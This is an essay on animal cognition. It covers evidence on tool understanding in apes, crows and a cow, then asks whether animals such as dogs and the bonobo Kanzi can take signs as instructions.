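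The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler ran some of the earliest careful tests of tool use, with captive chimpanzees on Tenerife during the First World War. His apes raked in fruit with sticks and piled up boxes to reach bananas. One, Sultan, pushed a thin cane into the end of a hollow one to make a longer stick, so he prepared his tool as well as using it. Köhler thought the apes had seen how the parts of the problem fitted together. But he also found that they stacked their boxes badly, as though they had little idea what keeps a pile standing. Epstein's pigeons later pushed a box under a toy banana by combining two habits, so a sudden solution may not show what an animal understands.

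### Food beside a trap

In 1994, the psychologists Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli published a test meant to separate understanding from habit. A clear tube lies on its side with a small trap hanging from its middle, and a piece of food sits inside the tube, next to the trap. The animal can use a stick to push the food away from the trap and out of the tube, but if it pushes from the wrong end, the food drops into the trap.

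In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, Visalberghi and Limongelli gave a tube with a trap in the middle to four capuchins that could already push food out of a plain tube. After 140 trials each, three of them were still choosing at random. The fourth, Rb, got 95% right over the last 60 trials, but further tests showed that she was following a rule of putting the stick into the end farther from the food. That rule works as long as the trap is in the middle, even if the monkey never notices the trap.

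Chimpanzees did somewhat better. In *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995) tested five chimpanzees, and two learned to choose the correct end before pushing. A second experiment ruled out the distance rule, and the researchers concluded that these two probably understood how pushing the stick affected the food.

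Experimenters then turned the tube over so that the trap pointed upwards and couldn't catch anything. Animals that had learned the task still avoided the trap. Many researchers inferred that the animals had only learned to move food away from something that looked a certain way.

Seed, Hanus and Call (2011), in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, explain why this was a poor control. An animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap, because the food comes out whichever end it pushes from. A person used to stepping round an open manhole may keep doing so after workmen replace the cover, and we wouldn't conclude that she doesn't know what holes do. If an animal did stop avoiding the trap, that wouldn't prove much either, because it might have understood that the trap was now harmless or it might not have recognised the trap upside down.

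Using a stick also made the task harder. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call used a wider tube so that apes could rake the food towards them instead of pushing it away, and nine of the ten preferred to rake. Two orangutans and a chimpanzee learned the task in an average of 44 trials. According to *How great apes perform on a modified trap-tube task* (2006), these three avoided the trap only when it worked, yet they failed the original version. Povinelli had found that nearly all his chimpanzees failed when they had to choose between two rakes, one of which would drag the food into a hole. But when other researchers gave chimpanzees a single rake and let them decide where to put it, 80% raked from the correct side on their first trial.

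Volter and Call (2014) report in *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes* that apes that moved a reward through a maze with their fingers did better than apes that had to use a tool. Their explanation is that an ape with a tool has to watch both how the tool is touching the reward and where the reward is on the surface, which may be more than it can attend to at once.

Young children also struggle with the trap tube. Horner and Whiten (2007) found that three- and four-year-olds tended to copy a demonstrator's actions whether or not those actions helped, while five- and six-year-olds mastered the task. Three-year-olds know a good deal about holes, so an animal's failure at the trap tube is weak evidence that it knows nothing about them.

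### Two traps

Amanda Seed and her colleagues Tebbich, Emery and Clayton designed a tube that avoids these problems, which they describe in *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus* (2006). The tube has two traps, and the bird pulls the food towards one or the other. One trap has a black disc across the bottom, so food that falls in stays there. In one version of the tube, the other trap is harmless because a disc across the top lets the food slide over it. In another version, the harmless trap has no disc, so the food falls through and the bird can pick it up.

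Seven of eight rooks learned to avoid the working trap, taking between 30 and 140 trials, and each bird that had learned one version solved the other immediately. But a rook could pass both versions just by avoiding any disc at the bottom. The researchers therefore put the two harmless traps, the one with a disc on top and the one with no disc, in a single tube.

They then changed which of these was safe. When they plugged the ends of the tube, food that slid over the disc got stuck inside, so the bird had to let it fall through the open trap. When they lowered the tube onto the shelf, food that fell through was out of reach, so the bird had to slide it over the disc. The bird therefore had to move food away from the black disc in one test and towards it in the other. In 20 trials of each test, six rooks chose at random and one female solved both.

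The researchers suggested that she may have succeeded by working out a rule that covered all the tubes, rather than by understanding the forces involved. Still, no rule based on how the disc looked would have worked in both tests.

In *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed*, Seed, Call and colleagues put the same problem in a box with finger holes, so that chimpanzees could move the food without a tool. All eight learned to avoid the trap in 40 to 100 trials, and one passed both of the harder tests. The researchers later gave chimpanzees a trap task that looked quite different. Those that had learned to solve the box solved the new task quickly, while all but one of the newcomers failed to solve it within 150 trials. The experienced chimpanzees may have learned something about holes and barriers, but they may also have learned to stop and look before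 moving food.

These results made chimpanzees look much more capable, but they are better evidence of how chimpanzees understand holes than of how they understand tools. An ape that moves a grape with her finger isn't using a tool. In every version of the trap task with a stick or a rake, the experimenters provided it ready to use, so no animal had to prepare, mend or improve a tool.

### Betty's wire

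The imaginary bird with the wire and the bucket had a real counterpart, a New Caledonian crow called Betty. In an experiment at Oxford, she and a male crow had to choose between a hooked wire and a straight one to lift a bucket of meat out of a tube. On the fifth trial, the male took the hooked wire away. Betty bent the straight one into a hook and pulled up the bucket.

*Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, 2002) reports that when the researchers then supplied only straight wires, the birds got the food in ten trials. In seven others, they dropped the wire into the tube and could not retrieve it. In nine of the ten successful trials, Betty made a hook and used it. She wedged one end of the wire in sticky tape, or held it with her feet, and pulled the other end sideways with her beak. She had used wire hooks before, but she had never seen anyone make one.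 Her only known experience with bendable material was an hour with some pipe cleaners a year earlier.

Betty had clearly prepared a tool, as Heidegger's carpenter does. By contrast, Weir and colleagues mention that Povinelli's chimpanzees repeatedly failed to straighten a bent pipe to fit it through a hole without coaching. Other researchers came to cite Betty as a remarkable case of causal reasoning.

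This interpretation fits less well with the fact that Betty first tried the straight wire, for about 15 seconds on average, in all but one of the trials in which she made a hook. If she had understood that a straight wire couldn't hold the handle, we might expect her to have skipped this step after the first few trials. Perhaps she thought it was worth a try, since the male once lifted the bucket with a straight wire.

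Field research then cast more doubt on Betty's inventiveness. Wild New Caledonian crows make hooked tools by snapping off a side branch and carving a hook from the joint where it met the stem. *Hook tool manufacture in New Caledonian crows* (Klump, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2015) examines this process in wild-caught birds. In *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016), 18 crows made 85 of these tools, and 10 of the crows also bent the shafts. Most held the stick underfoot and pulled with the bill. One pushed the tip against something hard, and another wedged the stick in a hole and pulled it sideways, much as Betty had done with her wire.

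Betty was caught in the wild when she was young, so she may have been doing what crows of her kind ordinarily do with sticks. A living stem springs back, so a crow has to bend it much further than its final shape. A crow that bends soft wire the same way will get a sharp bend, whether or not it wanted a hook. Rutz and colleagues point out that a task Betty could do without bending the wire would have been a simple and useful control. If she had bent it anyway, habit would have been the better explanation.

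A follow-up experiment is evidence that Betty understood how her tools worked. Weir and Kacelnik gave her aluminium strips, some of which she had to bend and others to straighten. According to *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools* (2006), she soon found new ways to bend the strips, and she changed them appropriately in four of the five trials that required straightening. A habit of bending sticks wouldn't by itself make a bird straighten one. But five trials are very few, and Rutz and colleagues say she developed her techniques over many attempts.

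The finding about wild crows makes Betty seem less exceptional, but it suggests that crows in general are more capable. When researchers gave eight crows a stick with one straight end and one slightly curved end, all eight used the curved end immediately. Five of them also bent the shafts of hooked tools that the researchers had made straight. Crows often adjust a shaft while foraging with it. This is good evidence that they prepare and improve their tools, even if the behavior is routine and much of the skill is inherited.

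Rutz and colleagues think rooks now provide the best case of hook-making from wire, because nobody has seen wild rooks use tools to get food. But wild rooks might bend twigs when they build nests. Inventing a hook is hard even for people. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* reports that children up to the age of five failed a similar task and most didn't succeed until they were eight. A five-year-old can understand why a hook works once she sees one, so we shouldn't treat failing to invent a tool as failing to understand it.

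The researchers who studied Betty became more cautious. In *Tool-Related Cognition in New Caledonian Crows* (2007), Bluff, Weir and colleagues argue that inherited tendencies and simple learning become less likely explanations as surprising observations accumulate, but add that "no adequate, non-verbal test for understanding exists".

### Cutting a leaf to a remembered shape

New Caledonian crows also cut tools from the barbed leaves of pandanus, or screw pine. In some places they cut the leaf in steps, which produces a tool sturdy at one end and pointed at the other. The shapes differ between populations and between individual birds. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes the crows as following templates, which are remembered shapes that they try to reproduce.

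Learning from parents could explain where a bird gets its template. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* notes that captive adult crows with no experience of pandanus tools don't make them when given the leaves, even if they are good with sticks. Young crows that end up making the tools have at least one parent that uses them. They watch their parents closely and take a year or more to become as good as them. But these facts are also consistent with young crows handling their parents' tools, then learning by trial and error which cuts to make.

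In 2018, the psychologist Sarah Jelbert and colleagues tested the idea of a template more directly. They taught crows to drop pieces of paper into a vending machine that gave food for one size of paper and not for another. The researchers then took the pieces away and gave the crows a large sheet. The crows tended to tear off pieces closer to the size that had earned food. They had no model to copy, so they seem to have worked from memory.

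A crow with a template has a standard by which a piece can be too big or too small, so it does more than respond to whatever piece is there. But the machine gave food for paper of a certain size because the experimenters had chosen that size, and there was nothing about the paper for a crow to understand. A crow could likewise faithfully copy the steps for making a pandanus tool without knowing that a sturdy end is easier to hold.

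To show that it knew more, a crow would have to depart from its template when the job required something else. Crows have at least replaced tools that were too short with longer ones in field studies mentioned in *New Caledonian crows attend to multiple functional properties of complex tools*. That is a sensible response to failure, but it doesn't involve mending the tool.

### The same plants, 5,000 kilometres apart

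The termite probes at Gombe raise a similar question about how much chimpanzees know. Pascual-Garrido and colleagues tested probes from 26 plant species, and those from the chimpanzees' favourite, *Monanthotaxis poggei*, were among the most flexible. Species that the chimpanzees used less often were 12% more rigid than the favourite, and species they never used were 175% more rigid.

Chimpanzees elsewhere in Tanzania favour some of the same plants. In Senegal, more than 5,000 km away, chimpanzees make termite probes from plants of the genus *Grewia*, which the Gombe apes also like. An ape in Senegal can't have learned this by watching apes at Gombe. Perhaps both groups recognise a good probe by feel, or have found by trial and error that probes from these plants bring out more termites.

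Trial and error would work only if flexible probes catch more termites, or at least cause less trouble in the tunnels. Pascual-Garrido and colleagues expect they do, but didn't measure it. They also tested samples they had cut themselves rather than the chimpanzees' own probes. Their conclusion that chimpanzees seem to share a technical understanding with human observers therefore goes beyond the bending tests, which show only that the choice of plants makes mechanical sense.

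In experiments, captive chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and gorillas have all chosen tools by how rigid they were. This evidence is limited, because the tools differed in rigidity much more than the stems at Gombe do. If a wild chimpanzee rejected a stiff stem from her favourite plant and took a flexible one from a plant she had never used, it would be hard to say that she was only looking for the right leaves. She would also come close to meeting John Campbell's requirements for understanding a tool.

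Choosing a plant is part of preparing a probe, and the chimpanzees at Gombe usually detach the material with their teeth. The study of plants does not cover whether they repair or improve their probes afterwards, as the chimpanzees at Goualougo do.

### A cow with a deck brush

Veronika, a pet Swiss Brown cow in Nötsch im Gailtal, Austria, scratches herself with sticks. Her owner, Witgar Wiegele, first noticed this more than a decade ago, when she was picking up fallen branches, and he later gave her sticks and rakes. Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and Alice Auersperg, of the University of Veterinary Medicine Vienna, published a study of her in *Current Biology* in January 2026.

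Researchers gave a cow named Veronika a deck brush and watched her use it over 70 trials, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Cow Named Veronika Can Scratch Her Back With a Broom*. She lifted the brush with her tongue, gripped it with her teeth and scratched the rear half of her body, which she couldn't otherwise easily reach. Scientific American's *A tool-using cow is challenging what we know about farm animal intelligence* reports that she scrubbed the thick skin of her upper body hard with the bristles, but used the smooth end of the stick to push gently on more sensitive areas underneath, such as the udder.

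Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg call this the use of a multipurpose tool. Among other nonhuman animals, researchers have documented it consistently only in chimpanzees. It is better evidence than the three times Musgrave and colleagues saw a chimpanzee turn its probe round, because Veronika did so repeatedly and matched each end to a part of her body. This suggests that she didn't treat the brush only as "the thing for itches", since it then wouldn't have mattered which end she used.

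Veronika could have learned all of this by feel, from one scratch to the next, since bristles presumably hurt on an udder and a smooth stick does little for an itch on a thick-skinned back. She may therefore know how each end feels in each place without knowing that the stiff bristles make the difference. The brush also relieves the itch directly, as a fence post does when a cow rubs against it, whereas a termite probe only helps an ape get food. Unlike a cow at a post, though, Veronika has to pick up the brush and arrange her grip before she gets any relief.

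Veronika chooses which end of the brush to use and changes her grip, but none of the reports describes her preparing, mending or improving a tool. Researchers could test whether she can alter one by giving her a brush with a sock over the bristles. If she pulled off the sock before scratching her back but left it on to scratch her belly, she would be altering the brush to suit the job.

Osuna-Mascaró thinks that other cattle may have her abilities but seldom live long enough, or have enough things to handle, for anyone to find out.

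### Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli's denial

The broadest argument against causal understanding in animals comes from "Darwin's Mistake" (2008), by Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli. They opposed Darwin's view that human and animal minds differ only in degree. According to their *relational reinterpretation hypothesis*, many animals perceive relations between things and reason about them, but only humans reinterpret those relations in terms of roles and causes that nobody can perceive.

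A heavy stone, for example, is hard to lift, dents the ground where it lies and makes a loud thud when it falls. An animal can notice each of these and learn to expect one from another. A person can also think of them all as effects of a single cause, the stone's weight, which she never sees or hears. Similarly, Povinelli and Henley say an animal can keep track of where a falling object will land without any idea of gravity.

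Povinelli and Henley accept that an animal can remember a great deal of what it has perceived and recombine it in countless ways to get what it wants. But they think it can't conceive of a role separately from the things that fill it. In their view, an ape may know that pulling a rope brings food and that pulling a hook does too, but she wouldn't think of the rope and the hook as two things that transmit force.

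Povinelli and Henley describe an experiment to show how hard it is to prove otherwise. Seven chimpanzees, all experts with tools, had to pull in a block that carried food and had an upright peg. They had either a familiar hook, a rope with a loop they could put over the peg, or a plain rope, which would move the block only if an ape draped it round the peg and held both ends. The apes made no mistakes with the hook, and the researchers wanted to know whether they could apply what they knew to the ropes.

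But Povinelli and Henley conclude that no possible result would have shown that the apes understood connection or force, since the apes' reasoning about what they could see and feel would explain any result. They think this applies to all tests of this kind. A task has to resemble an animal's past experience closely enough for the animal to make sense of it, yet differ enough that the animal can't solve it from past experience alone. There is no principled way to say when it differs enough, so inventing more versions of the trap tube won't help.

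This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats one clever solution as proof, but it also makes the hypothesis very hard to test. If perceptual reasoning can explain every success, no success counts against the hypothesis, and failures do little to support it. An ape who fails to unbend a pipe may lack the idea of shape, or may just not think of bending. If the argument is sound, nothing a silent carpenter did at her bench would show that she understood force. We believe she does largely because people can tell us what they understand, so the hypothesis depends partly on evidence that no animal could supply.

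### Weight, string and pictures of string

Seed and colleagues reply that there is a kind of knowledge between perception and human-style abstraction, which they call *structural knowledge*. Suppose a chimpanzee has learned to move food away from a barrier. If she knows the barrier only as a horizontal line, painting it or changing its shape could confuse her. If she knows it as something solid, a change of colour shouldn't matter, and she should be able to find it by touch in the dark. Using a blue line as a *symbol* for a barrier would be a further ability, and they agree that this kind of symbolic thought may be uniquely human.

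They tested this by letting six chimpanzees and six bonobos pull one of two strings with food tied to the far end. One string had a gap in the middle. Eight of the twelve apes learned to pull the unbroken string. The researchers also covered the middle of the strings with a lid and stuck another broken string and whole string on top, directly above the real ones. The gap on the lid looked much the same and was just as reliable a guide to the food, but none of the apes learned to use it in 100 trials. If the apes had only been learning that a gap on one side means no food on that side, the task with the lid should have been about as easy.

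Young children performed similarly. Seven of twelve children aged about three and a half solved the task with the strings in view, but none of the children that age who began with the lid could use the strings on top of it.

Daniel Hanus and Josep Call ran a similar comparison with weight. They hid food in one of two cups at the ends of a balanced beam. When they let go, the cup with the food sank, and chimpanzees chose the lower cup. In a control, the beam stayed level until the experimenter pushed one side down. The cup with the food ended up in the same place, but the chimpanzees chose at random. They had no general preference for lower cups, since they also chose at random when the beam had sloped from the start.

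In another experiment, chimpanzees had to find the one bottle of juice among five. When the juice bottle was heavier than the others, they soon learned to open it first. When it weighed the same but had a different colour, they didn't. In a separate study where both cues were arbitrary, apes learned to use weight no faster than colour, so the difference isn't simply that they find weight easier to notice.

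Crows also learn some connections more easily than others. In *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types*, Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues (2011) taught crows to drop stones into a tube of water to raise floating food. The crows learned to choose objects that worked, and some threw away useless ones before seeing what they did to the water. When the link between object and reward was arbitrary, the crows didn't learn which objects led to food. Keeping track of which objects had come before food would have worked equally well in both cases.

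Povinelli can still answer that all these animals used things they could perceive. The chimpanzees with the beam may have known only that a cup that goes down without a push usually has something in it. They could have learned that from branches and fruit, without any idea of weight as a hidden cause. Even so, they knew that the food made the beam tip when nobody pushed it, but not when the experimenter did. That already counts as causal understanding. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli deny animals something more demanding, and they could be right even if chimpanzees understand a good deal about why things work. An ape needs even less understanding to take a stem as a tool for getting termites.

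The evidence for crows is more mixed. Three of six crows solved the two-trap problem and then a task with a rake and a hole in a table, which looked nothing like the tube. Taylor (2020) takes this to show that they had formed a category that didn't depend on one appearance. But they failed a version of the tube with two holes, and he asks whether they had been thinking about gravity or only about whether the surface was continuous. Avoiding gaps will usually save a crow's food, but it doesn't help when there is a gap on both sides and the crow has to work out where the food will go after it falls.

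## Can an animal take something as an instruction?

A stick can be used to reach food because it is long and stiff, whoever is holding it. A red traffic light stops cars only because drivers take it as an instruction to stop. An animal could therefore know a lot about how its tools work and still be unable to take anything as an instruction.

Dogs respond to many things that aren't instructions. When a loud bang makes a dog flinch, the bang is a *trigger*, something that sets off a response whether or not the dog learns anything from it. When the dog hears keys jingle and runs to the front door, the jingle is a *signal*, because the dog uses it as a guide to something else, such as a walk. An *instruction* tells someone what to do, and a creature that takes something as an instruction treats some actions as following it and others as failing to. If an owner holds up a small rope toy and her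 dog fetches a big one from the next room, the dog may have taken the small toy as an instruction, or the sight of one rope toy may just have made it look for another.

### The hen's call

Many animal signals seem to inform and instruct at once. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) names these signals after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle books and explains their two sides with a grocery list, an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. When you shop from the list, it instructs you, so if you come home without the eggs, the mistake is in what you bought. When you use it as a record of what you bought, it informs you, so if it leaves out the eggs, the mistake is in the list.

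When a hen finds food and calls, her chicks come running. The call is an instruction to come and eat, and also a statement that there is food, because it can get the chicks fed only if there is. Millikan derives both meanings from the call's biological function. Hens have kept calling and chicks have kept coming because this fed the chicks often enough. A call with no food nearby is therefore false, even if every chick obeys it.

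To reason its way to food, a chick would have to believe there was food by the hen, want to eat, and put the two together. Millikan thinks real chicks skip this reasoning and simply run when the hen calls. She therefore regards two-sided signals, which describe and direct at once, as more primitive than pure descriptions or pure directions. An animal can use those only if it can combine a goal with facts about how to reach it.

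The hen's call has something like the content of an instruction, but a chick need not take it as one. If a chick ignored the call when full but went to the same spot later, when hungry, we would have more reason to think it had separated the fact in the call from the instruction, because it would have stored the fact without acting on it at the time.

Honeybees may do something a little like this. Millikan counts a bee's dance as two-sided because it indicates where nectar is and also sends other bees there. But she also mentions evidence that a bee doesn't follow a dance that places nectar where it has previously found a large body of water. The bee seems to check the dance against what it knows about the place, though perhaps a habit of avoiding water overrides its habit of following dances. Even then, the dance prompts action less automatically than the hen's call does.

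### The rat and the triangle

First Things' *Sensitivity to Intrinsic Rightness* describes an example from *The Language Animal*, a book by the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor. Taylor imagines training rats to go through a door marked with a triangle rather than one marked with a circle. A trained rat that goes through the triangle door and a person who looks at the door and says "triangle" both get it right, but Taylor thinks these are different kinds of rightness. The rat's choice is right because it leads to cheese, while the person's word is right because the shape is a triangle.

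Moving the cheese shows the difference. If we put it behind the circle, the circle door becomes the right one for the rat. But if we paid people to call the circle a triangle, "triangle" would still be the wrong name for it. Taylor says that using descriptive language requires sensitivity to this second kind of rightness. He makes the same point about chimpanzees that sign "banana" only when there are bananas around. They may have learned only which hand movements bring bananas or praise.

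This is a good reason not to credit the rat with the idea of a triangle, but it leaves open whether the rat could take the triangle as an instruction. A person can follow an arrow to the exit without having to describe the arrow. Following an instruction is also different from getting a good result, since a cook can follow a recipe exactly and end up with a horrible cake.

For Taylor's rat, following the triangle and getting cheese always go together, so we can't learn much from its success. The triangle may simply have come to attract it, as the bar may have attracted Brandom's rat. An experimenter could try to test this by putting a triangle on the wall where the path divides, with its sharpest corner pointing left or right. A rat drawn to triangles would go up to the wall, but one that learned to turn away from the triangle and go where it pointed would at least be using it as a guide.

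Impossible instructions are also revealing. *How Environment Can Reveal Semantic Capacities in Nonhuman Animals* (Lyn and Christopher, 2020) describes a bottlenose dolphin that had learned signals for various objects. When her trainers asked whether an object was in the pool, she could press one paddle for yes and another for no. Once, they told her to take one object to another that wasn't there, and she took it to the "no" paddle, which nobody had trained her to do. She might have combined two old habits, as Epstein's pigeons did with the box and the banana, but the combination made sense only because the second object was missing.

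### Wittgenstein's signpost

It is hard to explain how a person knows what to do when she sees an arrow. She might say it means "go the way the tip points", but those words are also signs that someone could misunderstand. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein turned this into a general problem about rules. With enough ingenuity, we can interpret a rule so that any given action follows it, or so that the same action breaks it. If so, a rule doesn't seem to determine what anyone should do.

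Wittgenstein replied in section 201 that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is *not* an interpretation. We show this grasp, from case to case, in what we call following the rule or going against it. A walker who sees the arrow normally just goes the way it points.

Wittgenstein used "interpretation" to mean replacing one expression of a rule with another. Primitive interpretation involves no expression of a rule, so his argument doesn't count against it. The argument also removes one objection to the idea that animals can follow rules. If following a rule always meant consulting an explanation of it, neither animals nor people could do it. Wittgenstein also compared following a rule to obeying an order, and pointed out that we learn to do this through training.

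But Wittgenstein's argument can also count against the rat. He wrote that a person goes by a signpost only if there is an established use of signposts, a custom, and that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it. The triangle has no established use among rats. If whatever the rat does on seeing the triangle counts as following it, the rat can miss the cheese but can never go against the sign. Philosophers still disagree about what kind of custom Wittgenstein required. Saul Kripke thought it had to belong to a community, while Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker thought that one individual's regular practice could be enough.

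The case for taking something as an instruction is stronger for a sheepdog than for the rat. Shepherds have a settled use for their whistles, and a shepherd corrects a dog that turns the wrong way. A good dog will also turn left for the same whistle on an unfamiliar hill with unfamiliar sheep. The dog takes part in this custom, but only the shepherd enforces it, so Haugeland would say that the standard is the shepherd's alone. This seems too strict if we are asking only whether the dog grasps what the shepherd is telling it to do. A new recruit can follow an order to turn left without being in a position to correct the sergeant.

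### Blocks, copies and model rooms

A sheepdog has had plenty of time to learn its whistles, so a stricter test is whether an animal can work out what a new sign means. In *Comprehension of novel communicative signs by apes and human children* (1997), Tomasello, Call and Gluckman tested this with six chimpanzees, three orangutans and 48 children aged two and a half or three. One adult hid a reward in one of three containers. Another adult then tried to help by pointing at the right container, putting a small wooden block on top of it or holding up an exact copy of the container.

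The children used all three signs, though they did best with pointing, which they already knew. No individual ape did better than chance with a sign unless it already had a lot of experience with it. Tomasello and his colleagues suggested that the children understood that the adult was trying to tell them something, even when they weren't sure what. The apes had to learn each sign separately as a cue that predicted food.

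Tomasello (2006) writes that the apes did poorly on the pointing task even though they were attentive and motivated on almost every trial, and that apes also did poorly when a trained chimpanzee gave a similar cue. They may have misunderstood the helper's motives rather than the signs. Chimpanzees usually compete for food, so an ape may see no reason to think that a block on a container is meant to help it.

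Signs that look like what they mean didn't help much either. *Comprehension of iconic gestures by chimpanzees and human children* reports an experiment in which 11 chimpanzees and 24 four-year-olds learned to get rewards from devices in two places, using a different action at each place. An adult then mimed one of the actions to show where to go. The children used the mime to find the reward, but the chimpanzees didn't, although they had learned both actions.

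Chimpanzees have done better with scale models. In 1999, Sarah Boysen, who tested Sheba with the sweets, worked with Valerie Kuhlmeier and another colleague on an experiment in which two chimpanzees watched someone hide a miniature food item in one of four places in a model of a room. The real food was in the matching place in the real room. An adult female found it more often than expected by chance, but a young male didn't. The researchers then tested seven chimpanzees with a model of their outdoor enclosure. Some of the adults succeeded, while others kept to search routes that didn't depend on the model. Kuhlmeier and Boysen later increased the penalty for a wrong first search, and some of the apes that had failed improved. Perhaps these apes had understood the model but had little reason to use it when they could search everywhere without penalty.

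An ape could succeed by matching what it saw, for example by going to the big blue box after seeing food go into the little blue box. Kuhlmeier and Boysen therefore changed which features matched. Chimpanzees could still find the item when either the colours or the shapes didn't match, and when the objects matched but their positions didn't. So they weren't relying on a single likeness, though they might have been combining several.

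Experiments with children show why matching isn't quite the same as taking the model to stand for the room. The psychologist Judy DeLoache found that three-year-olds usually solve a task like this and two-and-a-half-year-olds usually don't. But the younger children did well when she convinced them that a machine had shrunk the room, so they could evidently match the hiding places. They seem to have found it hard to treat the model as both a thing in its own right and a sign for something else. We can't tell from the chimpanzees' success whether they were only matching hiding places or also taking the model to stand for the room.

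The model only shows where the food is, and the wish to eat comes from the ape. In Millikan's terms, the ape is using something close to a pure description, so this is better evidence that chimpanzees can combine facts with goals than that they can take instructions.

### Fetching from a copy

Dogs are much more used to people telling them things. In *Domestic dogs comprehend human communication with iconic signs* (2009), Kaminski, Tempelmann and colleagues showed dogs a replica or a photograph of the item they were supposed to fetch. Science News' *Dogs show a fetching communication savvy* describes an owner holding up a full-size or miniature copy of a toy, and a border collie finding the real one among the toys in the next room and bringing it back. Both dogs that knew many words and dogs without that training succeeded with replicas, many on the first trial, but they were less consistent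 with photographs.

Some of this could be matching, with a dog that has seen a rope toy simply picking the toy that looks most like it. A miniature is a poorer match than a full-size copy, and a photograph is flat and smells of paper. Olney argues in *Symbolic, Indexical, and Iconic Communication with Domestic Dogs* that we have to consider a dog's senses and evolved tendencies before deciding what kind of sign something is for it.

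Matching explains which toy the dog chose, but not why it left the replica in its owner's hand and went to get something else. The dogs' experience of playing fetch may explain that. The owner could test this by washing the replica in front of the dog or putting it away in a drawer. A dog that set off for the next room anyway would be responding to the sight of the replica, whereas one that waited until its owner held the replica out to it would be distinguishing between seeing a toy and being asked for one.

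The evidence on whether dogs make this distinction is mixed. Dogs have followed a person's point while ignoring an arm that she stretched out to look at her watch. But they seem less discriminating about objects. Riedel, Buttelmann and colleagues (2005), in *Domestic dogs (Canis familiaris) use a physical marker to locate hidden food*, found that dogs could use a marker to choose between two cups, and that seeing the hand that placed it helped them. Yet they followed the marker just as readily when the person seemed to have dropped it there by accident. An accidental drop isn't an instruction, so in this case the dogs were probably treating the marker as a signal.

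It is also unclear whether a dog takes a pointing hand to mean "the food is there" or "go there". If the gesture is a Millikan signal, it means both. But suppose a dog watches its owner put food in the left cup and then point to the right one. If the dog goes right, it is treating the gesture as an order. If it goes left, it may be treating the gesture as information it knows to be wrong.

### Lemonade in the Coke

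Kanzi, a male bonobo born in 1980, grew up among people who used signs with him every day. *Bo-NO-bouba-kiki* describes his board of 395 lexigrams, or word symbols. *Spontaneous Symbol Acquisition and Communicative Use By Pygmy Chimpanzees (Pan paniscus)* (Savage-Rumbaugh, McDonald and colleagues, 1986) reports that he began to pick up lexigrams at about two and a half by watching people use them, whereas the chimpanzees Sherman and Austin had needed explicit training. He also came to understand spoken English words.

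Understanding a word can mean more than one thing. Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues describe how a child may at first respond to "get your ball" only when the ball is in front of her. Later she can stop what she is doing, leave the room and come back with the ball, and by then the words are no longer just part of a routine.

In 1993, Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues published a comparison of Kanzi, who was eight when they tested him, and a two-year-old girl named Alia. They gave each more than 600 spoken requests, most of them new and some deliberately odd. On many trials, the speaker was out of sight behind a one-way mirror, and the people with Kanzi wore headphones so they couldn't give him hints. He carried out about 72% of the requests correctly, and Alia about 66%.

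Kanzi could have carried out many of these requests correctly just by knowing individual words. If he heard "knife" and "apple", there was only one sensible thing to do. Requests that make equal sense either way round are a better test, and *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes* reports his responses to them. He poured the Coke in the lemonade when asked to, and on another trial he poured the lemonade in the Coke. He put a tomato in some oil. When asked to put some oil in the tomato, he picked up a bottle of baby oil and poured it into a bowl with the tomato.

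He was less sure of himself in games with people. When he heard that Rose was going to chase him, he put down his bowl, signed "chase" and ran. When he heard that he was going to chase Rose, he moved towards her and seemed to wait for her to run, but she didn't, and in the end she chased him.

Kanzi could have followed the requests about the drinks with a simple rule, such as putting the first thing named into the second. But he would still have had to use word order, which separate associations with "Coke" and "lemonade" couldn't explain. His grammar did have limits. The linguist Robert Truswell later pointed out that Kanzi did badly when asked to fetch two things, and often brought only one.

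Kanzi may have poured the drinks to please people, as the rat chose a door to get cheese, and Charles Taylor could raise this as an objection. But people also follow instructions to please somebody, and a wish to please wouldn't explain which drink Kanzi poured into the other. Pouring lemonade into Coke met no need of his better than pouring Coke into lemonade, and his past rewards couldn't determine his response to a new request. Only the request itself could, so these pairs of requests are much better evidence than the rat's success that an animal can take something as an instruction.

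### Juice that isn't there

Kanzi also took part in a pretend tea party, which Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye reported in *Science* in February 2026. He first had to point to whichever of two containers held real juice, and he was right on all 18 trials. An experimenter then pretended to fill two clear, empty cups from an empty jug and to pour one of them back. Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (2026) reports that when the experimenter asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the cup that still held pretend juice on 34 of 50 trials. Guessing would produce a score that good less than once in a hundred attempts. When the experimenters pretended to put a grape in each of two jars and then to empty one, he was right on 31 of 45 trials.

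A tilted jug presents a problem similar to that of an instruction, though it isn't one. Nothing in the cups makes one answer better than the other. Pointing to a particular cup is correct only within the game, and only if tilting the jug counts as pouring.

Kanzi might have believed that the cup really contained juice. To test this, Bastos and Krupenye put a cup of real juice beside an empty one, pretended to fill the empty one and asked which he wanted. He chose the real juice on 14 of 18 trials. Krupenye argues in Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* that Kanzi would have chosen the two cups equally often if he had thought both held juice.

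The bonobo couldn't have learned the answers in the pretend trials from rewards, because he got none for being right. ScienceBlog's *The bonobo who can pretend* adds that if he had just been choosing the cup the experimenters drew attention to, he would have chosen the other one.

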